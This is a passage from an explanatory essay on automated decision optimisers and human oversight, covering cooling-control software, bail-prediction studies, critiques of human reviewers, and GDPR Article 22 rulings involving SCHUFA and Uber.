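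The project also showed how much human work goes into an optimiser before it acts. In early versions of the forecasting model, the control settings had almost no effect on the forecasts. The old controller had rarely varied those settings, so the model could predict past energy use quite well from the weather and the load alone, but it was useless for choosing what to do. The team discovered this by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing its forecasts with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. The team built these comparisons into a score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new version. They also wrote rules for how many chillers to run instead of leaving that choice to the model, because the effects of that choice lasted much longer than those of the other settings.

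### Speed, consistency and accuracy

Gao illustrates the problem of scale with ten pumps that can each run at ten speeds, which gives ten billion possible combinations. A real plant has far more equipment. A five-minute cycle also means 288 decisions a day at every site. Nobody could compare the options properly at that rate, so a person who had to approve each action would mostly be trusting the software's search.

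Benefit claims arrive more slowly and involve fewer options, so the case for using an optimiser on them depends more on consistency and accuracy. It draws on research that Meehl began in 1954. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the 2000 review that Recht cites, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than professionals at predicting human health and behaviour. Grove and Meehl conclude in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the professional.

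For those who favour automation, it is usually enough that a formula predicts as well as a caseworker, because the formula costs less to apply and gives two households with the same recorded facts the same answer, whichever caseworker is on duty. The weakness of this research for their purposes is that it compares predictions and does not establish that an office acting on the better prediction also makes the better decision.

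Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues come closer to testing decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). When police arrest someone in New York City, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial in jail or at home. The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that state law required judges to consider. They then asked what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

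Nobody knows how the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues could work around this because cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are stricter than others. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100, the researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release they know, and have the model pick the ten riskiest to jail. This leaves 80 people free, the same number as under the strict judge, so the researchers can compare how many in each group missed court.

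In Kleinberg and colleagues' main simulation, the model's choices would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures to appear. They also found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities among those jailed. These are large effects for a change in who is jailed, with no new spending on courts or police.

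The result is a simulation, because no court handed its decisions to the model. Judges might also have had good reasons for choices that look like mistakes when failure to appear is the only measure. A judge who releases a risky defendant may be thinking of the job or home that the defendant would lose in jail. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later examined this possibility in 758,027 New York decisions, in a study described by Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. He found that the decisions of at least 32 per cent of the judges were "inconsistent with expected utility maximization". Roughly, accurate predictions and a consistent way of weighing the harms could not together explain what those judges did. The other judges may have had consistent reasons, and the finding doesn't show that those reasons were wrong.

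The benefits office's figure of 2,400 euros for wrongly stopping a payment is crude, but it supports the case for automation because people can read it, argue about it and change it. Without such a figure, each caseworker still weighs wasted money against unpaid rent, and may weigh them differently from one case to the next without anyone noticing.

### When the objective is wrong

The trouble with this argument is that an optimiser pursues a wrong objective as efficiently as a right one. Suppose the benefits office lets its software learn from experience. It credits the software with 600 euros for every payment stopped, but charges it 2,400 euros instead if the household appeals and wins. The charge depends on successful appeals because they are how the office usually learns of its mistakes, so a household that wrongly loses its allowance and never appeals counts as a saving.

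Consider two households. The first has a 70 per cent chance of no longer qualifying, and if the office stopped its payment wrongly, it would appeal and win nine times in ten. On the office's books, the expected gain from stopping its payment is

0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 600 − 0.9 × 2,400) = −210 euros.

The second household has only a 50 per cent chance of no longer qualifying. It would appeal just one time in twenty, perhaps because nobody there reads official letters easily. Its figure is

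0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × (0.95 × 600 − 0.05 × 2,400) = 525 euros.

The software therefore keeps paying the first household and cuts off the second, which is more likely to be entitled to the money. If the office counted the harm to everyone it wrongly cut off, stopping the second payment would have an expected loss of 900 euros. More accurate forecasts would make this worse, because the software would get better at finding people who don't appeal.

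Objectives in real systems can have milder versions of this fault. PUE is a ratio, and Kava noted that taking servers offline would normally make a data centre less efficient by this measure. Suppose the computers at a site draw 10 megawatts and everything else draws 1.2, which gives a PUE of 1.12. Staff then switch off two megawatts of idle servers, and the overhead falls to 1.1 megawatts. Total consumption drops from 11.2 to 9.1 megawatts, but the PUE rises to about 1.14. An optimiser that controlled the servers and had PUE as its objective would leave the idle ones running. Google's software controlled only the cooling, so for a given computing load, a lower ratio always meant a lower total.

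Even then, the ratio covers only part of what people care about. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's data centres are becoming more efficient, yet the company's electricity use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions all reached record levels in 2025 because it was building so many. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than air cooling but more water. In Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026), Google argues that evaporation can be better for the environment where water is plentiful, and says it chose air cooling for a new data centre in India after studying the local supply. Google says it balances carbon-free energy against responsibly sourced water when choosing how to cool each site. Software that could choose between the two methods but minimised only electricity would pick evaporation even where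 water is scarce.

### What constraints, alarms and fallbacks can do

A constraint limits the damage from a wrong objective even if nobody has noticed the error. With its cap of 40 stops a week, the imaginary office's software can do at most 96,000 euros of harm a week, by the office's own valuation. A constraint can also protect something the objective leaves out, for example by setting a maximum amount of water per day. In both cases, somebody has to think of the constraint beforehand.

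Luo and colleagues found it difficult to specify limits even for cooling equipment. They ended up with 59 constraints on actions and 24 on outcomes. Building managers could easily recognise when something was wrong, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some of their rules contradicted one another, and occasionally the software had no permitted action left. Other rules were too strict and ruled out sensible moves that the old controller was making. The team found several of these by regularly comparing the two systems' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax them.

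A second check, like the one in Google's local control system, catches a dangerous instruction that the first check misses. It helps less if both checks share a fault. Luo and colleagues saw temperature sensors drift from their correct readings over time, and if two checks use the same faulty thermometer, both may allow an action that overheats the building. The confidence estimate also doesn't protect against a wrong objective. The models' predictions of how much electricity an action will use may agree perfectly even if electricity was the wrong thing to minimise.

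Alarms can miss errors in a similar way. They go off when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, which works well for a server hall, where overheating shows up on a thermometer within minutes. In the benefits example, the obvious alarm would track the number of successful appeals, but that number would stay low because the software had picked households that were unlikely to appeal. To detect the error, the office would need information that doesn't depend on appeals. For instance, staff could thoroughly investigate a random sample of the stopped claims each month.

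A fallback needs a safe state to return to. Google's system can return to the plant's previous control rules, and the benefits office can resume paying everyone while it looks into a problem. A court deciding on bail has no such state, since jail harms a defendant who would have come back and release carries risk. Falling back also doesn't always undo the harm already done. An overheated hall cools down once the old controls take over, but an evicted family doesn't get its home back when the payments restart.

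Supporters of the optimiser fairly reply that caseworkers can follow a wrong objective too, such as closing as many claims as possible because their office rewards it. Correcting an objective in software changes every decision from the next day on, without retraining hundreds of people. But a mistake in the software reaches every case just as quickly, as Robodebt's averaging rule did. Much therefore depends on how soon the results reveal an error and whether anyone who sees them has the authority to change the objective. The operators of a cooling plant can see a rise in energy use within the hour. A benefits office might need months to learn that it has been cutting off the wrong families, and it will learn this only if somebody asks them.

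## The case against relying on individual reviewers

An office worried that its optimiser will cut off the wrong families could have a caseworker approve every decision. Critics say this often reassures the public without protecting the families. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the danger with two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment. One follows the plans automatically, while the other has a doctor review each one. A growing number of studies find that people are more comfortable with AI when a person is involved, but the evidence that reviewers make such systems safer is much weaker. Patients may therefore trust a plan more because a doctor approved it, even if her review made no difference.

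### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

The best-known version of this criticism is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green collected 41 documents from around the world on how people should oversee government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen require that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

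Green argues that none of these requirements protects people reliably. An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them without properly reviewing them, as Wagner feared. Many of the laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but the harm may already have happened, and many people don't know about the right or can't afford to use it.

Discretion allows staff to reject a bad recommendation, but most research available in 2022 suggested that they were poor at telling bad recommendations from good ones. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

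The documents that call for meaningful involvement don't define it precisely, but it generally means that reviewers have the authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that judges already have this authority and often use it badly, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it. A score can also influence a reviewer who doesn't simply defer to it. Judges, law students and members of the public in simulated court cases gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. A caseworker who sees that a household is 86 per cent likely to be ineligible may similarly give less thought to what will happen to its rent.

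This evidence shows that an agency shouldn't assume its reviewers will catch errors, a warning the European Data Protection Supervisor has since repeated in its own list of false assumptions. Reviewers can sometimes catch them, however. Green acknowledges the study of the Allegheny child-welfare hotline, where workers overrode many faulty scores.

### Why checking can be harder than deciding

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses automatic control systems whose operators must take over when something abnormal happens. Designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as they can. But their own mistakes can be a major source of trouble, and they leave the operator with whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020)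 quotes her warning that "taking away the easy parts of the task" can make the difficult parts harder.

If the benefits office automates all its simple claims, its caseworkers will see only the difficult ones, such as a claim from a separated couple who still share an address. They will no longer handle the ordinary claims from which they learned what a normal household's records look like, so they may become worse at spotting abnormal records.

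Green adds that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The In-Mind article gives the example of a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time and doctors who are right 80 per cent of the time. If the benefits software and a caseworker have the same accuracy, make their mistakes independently and can only choose between "pay" and "stop", 100 claims will on average divide like this:

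| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 72 | 18 |
| Software wrong | 8 | 2 |

The caseworker and the software disagree on 26 claims. If she overrides it on all 26, she corrects eight of its ten errors. But she also overturns 18 correct recommendations, so the office's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. To improve on the software, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides. That is easier if, like the hotline workers, she has information that the software lacks.

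Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe how policymakers overlook this problem by falling into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that algorithms are fast and consistent and that people are flexible, and expects a combination of the two to have all three qualities. Crootof and colleagues warn that it can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. In the benefits office, claims might wait three weeks for a signature, and two caseworkers might still treat identical households differently. A caseworker with only four minutes per claim also has no time to phone anyone, so the household doesn't get the individual attention that was supposed to justify the delay.

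One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. Staff relying on these instruments took actions that uncovered the core. This looks like human error, but replacing the staff would have left the next shift with the same misleading control panel.

People still contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault, although few of their own solutions would work without it. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person in the loop can have purposes other than correcting errors, such as justifying a decision or protecting the dignity of the person it affects. A caseworker who listens to a family may be worth employing even if she rarely improves on the software. In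 that case, the office should say that listening is her job and find another way to catch the software's errors.

### How a reviewer can protect a faulty system

Green's other main objection is that requiring human oversight can lead people to accept an algorithm they would otherwise reject. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, in sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to use the scores, provided that they exercised discretion and saw a list of the concerns. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

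Green finds this reasoning circular, because the scores can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there is no point in using them otherwise. The court might fairly answer that judges often consider evidence that turns out to make no difference. But the court still doubted the scores' accuracy, and it left individual judges to deal with those doubts.

The reviewer can also take the blame for other people's choices. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong match from a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more, but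 holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The benefits caseworker would be in this position if the payroll feed ran two months late, she had no way of knowing, and the office disciplined her for each family she wrongly cut off.

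Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, argues that organisations use human oversight as a management tool, to balance efficiency against legal compliance and to distribute liability. Oversight can therefore be useful to an organisation even if the reviewer catches no errors, which may help to explain why the requirement for it survives so much criticism.

### Making the institution justify the algorithm

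Green would allow government agencies to use some algorithms, but not without oversight. An agency would have to justify each algorithm in writing and then obtain public approval before using it.

The written case begins with whether the algorithm is acceptable at all. Green thinks that some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, violate basic rights however accurate they are or however well people supervise them. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders can examine its code and training data. The two considerations combine as follows:

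| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

The agency also has to show that people and the algorithm work well together. The benefits office might first ask members of the public to judge mock claims, some with wrong recommendations, to find the most obvious problems with the design. It would then repeat the test with its own caseworkers. It could adopt the software only if the results suggested that the caseworkers made better decisions with it and could do the checking the office expected of them. After adoption, it would keep monitoring their overrides for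 problems such as racial disparities. Green found that none of the 41 policies required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before use.

The agency then publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to accept it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use and wait for the city council to approve it after a public meeting. A similar rule in Australia might have revealed the 2014 legal advice against Robodebt's averaging method before the first debt notice was sent, although a department that ignored its lawyers might also have left their advice out of its report.

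A weakness of the proposal is that when the evidence is unclear, people continue to decide without the algorithm, and nobody has to prove that they do so well. The simulation of New York bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that this default could be harmful. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, favours automation much more than Green does. Lobel finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most strongly on a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, despite what Lobel considers significant evidence that automation works well in areas such as health care and transport. Doubts about reviewers can thus lead to either stricter or looser control of algorithms, depending on how far one trusts the algorithms.

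### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the interaction between one person and one machine, which is the focus of most of this debate. The argument draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through dealings with others. If so, training and a better screen will achieve little when a caseworker works in isolation.

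Banks's first concern is relationships among colleagues. A caseworker who is unsure about a seasonal worker's income might once have asked the person at the next desk. A precise-looking score can make the question seem unnecessary, and over time both lose the habit of discussing hard claims. Banks also cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the chatbots that did this. That finding is more relevant to an office where caseworkers talk through claims with a chatbot, and doesn't transfer directly to the benefits software, which only gives a score.

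Reviewers also need contact with developers, because a caseworker who spots a recurring error can correct only the claim she is handling. Developers learn more by watching how an office works than by interviewing one expert. Finally, reviewers need contact with the people the decisions affect, who can supply facts missing from the file, as students did for the advisers at Georgia State.

Banks offers this as a theory, and the displacement of colleagues' conversations is a prediction. An office could test it by comparing how often teams that discuss their claims and teams that don't detect seeded cases.

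### Four conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers consider the evidence mixed and think oversight can work under the right conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and propose that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the caseworker can change the system or its effects. If she chooses "pay", the money has to arrive. She lacks this power if the software flags the same claim again overnight and stops the payment.

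*Epistemic access* means that the reviewer knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and how to reduce it. She needs to see the payroll records, know that they may be two months old and understand what a probability of 0.86 means, but she doesn't need to understand every calculation. Sterz and colleagues suggest that forming her own view of the claim before seeing the software's output may help.

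*Self-control* means that a reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work too dull for an ordinary person to concentrate on. A caseworker on her eightieth claim of the day may have the right button and documents but still not take in what she is reading.

A reviewer has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A bonus for closing claims would work against this. Requiring a written report for every override might too, although the rule seems sensible. Having to explain herself could make her more careful, but it could also lead her to accept a recommendation she believes is wrong if she can't think how to justify rejecting it.

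According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This makes Elish's complaint more precise. A caseworker who couldn't have known about the late payroll feed lacked epistemic access, so on this account she wasn't morally responsible for the errors it caused, regardless of her job description. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

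The conditions are useful for finding faults in a caseworker's job, but they don't fully answer Green. They require the caseworker to know enough to recognise a wrong recommendation, but it is unclear whether anyone can know enough when the software is usually better than she is. Sterz and colleagues point to designs that change the task. In one, the software gives a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person picks one. On certain tasks, people chose more accurately when the software had narrowed the options this way. The caseworker would then spend her time on claims the software couldn't settle, but she would never see those for which it gave a single, wrong answer.

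### Where the two camps agree

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Green thinks better design would probably improve oversight, but calls the extent of the improvement an open empirical question. On the other side, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, whose many contributors include two from the Sterz team, cites both Green and Elish in warning that a reviewer's presence may create an illusion of control and make the reviewer a scapegoat. The legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the requirements of the EU's AI Act under the reviewer's authority, comprehension and environment, which overlap with the four conditions. According to Leiden University (2026), she also cautions against assuming that a person in the loop makes decisions safer or fairer.

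Both camps also want somebody to watch the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends at least three layers of oversight: people who can correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce the rules. But extra layers don't automatically help. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave a problem to the other.

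Green and Goldenfein also both call for evidence that oversight works, though it may be hard to obtain. Goldenfein criticises researchers for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments. This objection applies to some of the studies behind Green's argument and to the laboratory tests that Green proposes. A caseworker who judges mock claims for an afternoon may behave quite differently after using the same software for two years.

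The main disagreement is over what to do before good evidence exists. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does, so the benefits office could not switch its software on until a trial had shown that its caseworkers could check it. Green also thinks that even perfect reviewers could make matters worse by making a system that nobody should use look respectable. Sterz and colleagues caution against dismissing oversight before people have agreed on what makes it effective.

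## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

Adding a reviewer changes an organisation's legal position even if the reviewer never catches an error. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has special rules for solely automated decisions. These rules stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do.

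### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment "without any human intervention". Stopping a family's monthly allowance would clearly meet the third condition.

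The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although its wording suggests a right that people have to claim. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody objects.

An organisation may still fully automate a decision in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must provide safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include the same three. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

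The benefits office has no contract with the households, and a family that depends on the allowance can hardly refuse consent freely. To run the automated version lawfully, the office would therefore need legislation that authorises automated decisions and protects the people they affect. The advisory version would not have to meet Article 22's conditions, but the rest of the GDPR, including the duty to keep data accurate, would still apply.

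If a caseworker decides a claim herself, the decision falls outside Article 22. If she only looks at it after the household complains, her review is one of the safeguards that the article requires, and the payment may already have stopped by then.

### When a score is already a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

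In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another organisation "draws strongly" on that score when it agrees, carries out or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads banks to refuse a loan.

The judges wanted to close a gap that would have left OQ with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would have made no decision. The bank generally couldn't explain it either, because it doesn't have the information.

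The ruling doesn't set a percentage for "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether refusing 70 per cent of applicants with low scores would be. Like any agreement rate, the refusal rate also can't show whether bank staff examined the applications or simply followed the score.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling reaches beyond credit agencies. The benefits office calculates its own scores and makes its own decisions, so a household at least knows whom to ask. But Hamburg's data protection regulator saw wider implications, and on the day of the judgment it compared credit agencies with AI systems that help to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. An office that bought its scores from a supplier and nearly always followed them would be in a very similar position to the banks in the SCHUFA case.

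### What an explanation must contain

If a decision is solely automated, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor in an automated assessment.

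According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

In the benefits office's redundancy case, the software estimated a probability of 0.86 that the household no longer qualified. A useful explanation might be that the software had treated a single redundancy payment as regular income, and that without it the estimate would have been 0.35 and the allowance would have continued. The family could then see the mistake and send the redundancy letter, but they still wouldn't know that the 0.8 threshold depends on the office's choice to value a wrongful stop at 2,400 euros. That figure is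 arguably one of the principles the office "actually applied".

An organisation that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law can't exclude the person's right of access as a general rule just because a trade secret is involved.

### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

A Dutch case about drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud centred on the meaning of "solely". Uber permanently closed four drivers' accounts and maintained that people had made the decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then decided what to do. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's information. On paper, their job was much like that of a benefits caseworker who opens the file.

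Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that a lower court in Amsterdam found in March 2021 that there had been enough human intervention. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

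BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives the fullest account of the court's reasoning. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them respond, so it treated those three decisions as solely automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver in person before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

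WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Krakow and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver before deciding on a permanent ban. Its summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. This is probably an error, since it contradicts the other accounts and WageIndicator's own description of the court's reasoning.

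The same company could thus make a solely automated decision about one driver and a human decision about another. The classification depended on what Uber could show its staff had done in each case. An interview is only indirect evidence that a person made the decision, because it doesn't prove that the driver's answers could have changed the result. A company could add a short scripted phone call and keep deciding as before.

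Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the checks. The court found that refusing all information was disproportionate. In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros to two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, for not complying with the ruling, as Faragher (2023) reported in *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*.

### The fine of 824,990,000 euros

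In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took the complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

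The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. In its defence, reported by Sterling for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined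 nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said the policies were "discontinued years ago".

The authority agrees that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final decision.

The number of drivers and the age of the policies affect the size of the fine more than the question of whether Uber broke the law. The fine equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half of the 4 per cent maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber's claim that people reviewed permanent removals matters more. If they did, a court would have to examine what the reviewers actually did, as the Court of Appeal did in 2023. For the temporary suspensions, the dispute may be about whether a brief loss of income is a significant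 effect, since two days without work could be minor for some drivers but leave others unable to pay their rent.

Another Dutch case concerns much smaller individual decisions. In a collective claim described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software assigns trips to drivers and sets their pay for each one. One fare may be too small to count as significant, but thousands of them make up a driver's income. The claim could therefore affect any optimiser that makes many small choices about the same people.

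### The UK's move to permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions, even significant ones, if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

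Two restrictions remain. An organisation generally can't use sensitive data in such a decision without explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or a law must require or authorise it. This restriction would apply to a benefits office that assesses disability claims, because it uses health data. Organisations also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the Act approves in advance, for such a decision.

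The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. In June, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presented the text as a draft, and the previous version was to stay available until the ICO finalised the new one.

According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the draft requires the reviewer to take an active part and have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. It doesn't count designing or building the system as meaningful involvement, because designers work before any real decision and can't directly influence a particular outcome. An optimiser is therefore solely automated under the draft, however carefully the director set its limits. The legal category stays the same even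 if limits set in advance control the software better than a caseworker would.

The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. This exclusion may be hard to apply, because an agency could, for example, describe Robodebt's income averaging as applying a fixed rule. It would be odd if a decision with such serious effects were exempt from the safeguards because the arithmetic was simple.

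Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment, based on voluntary contact with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many of the employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the tools were making significant decisions about candidates, often with no meaningful human involvement. Findings from such a group can't show how common this is among employers in general, but they do show that an organisation's own label for its tool is unreliable.

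The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, may give too much weight to organisations' own labels for their systems. It reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that true use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. If the recruitment findings are typical, some of those systems are making the decisions themselves.

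The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same problem in a report published on 14 September 2026. It warned that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", and argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. This could be a demanding standard, since a trained caseworker who sees a score of 0.86 before she opens the file might fail it. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that she needs permission and practical power to act on her judgement in the time available. The committee can only make recommendations, so the law stays as it is unless the government acts on them.

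### A pending change to Article 22

The EU may loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also state that an organisation can make a decision by automated means alone even if a person could have made it.

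The change would probably matter most for contracts. A driver can currently argue that automated removal isn't "necessary" for the contract when an employee could review the account. The new wording would weaken that argument. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new wording, though Uber might still have broken the law by telling drivers too little. The change was still a proposal in August 2026.

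Regulators have been trying to define the current rule more precisely. The Dutch data protection authority began consulting on meaningful human intervention in March 2025. Its draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to exercise that authority when warranted.

### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information. The law applies from 1 July 2027.

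In the procedure described in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the reviewer can use personnel records, examples of the person's work, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. The employer has to disregard the software's output if the reviewer finds nothing to support it or concludes that it is wrong, misleading or incomplete. If the employer goes ahead with the decision, it must tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a person confirmed the result. The worker can also ask for a description of the data.

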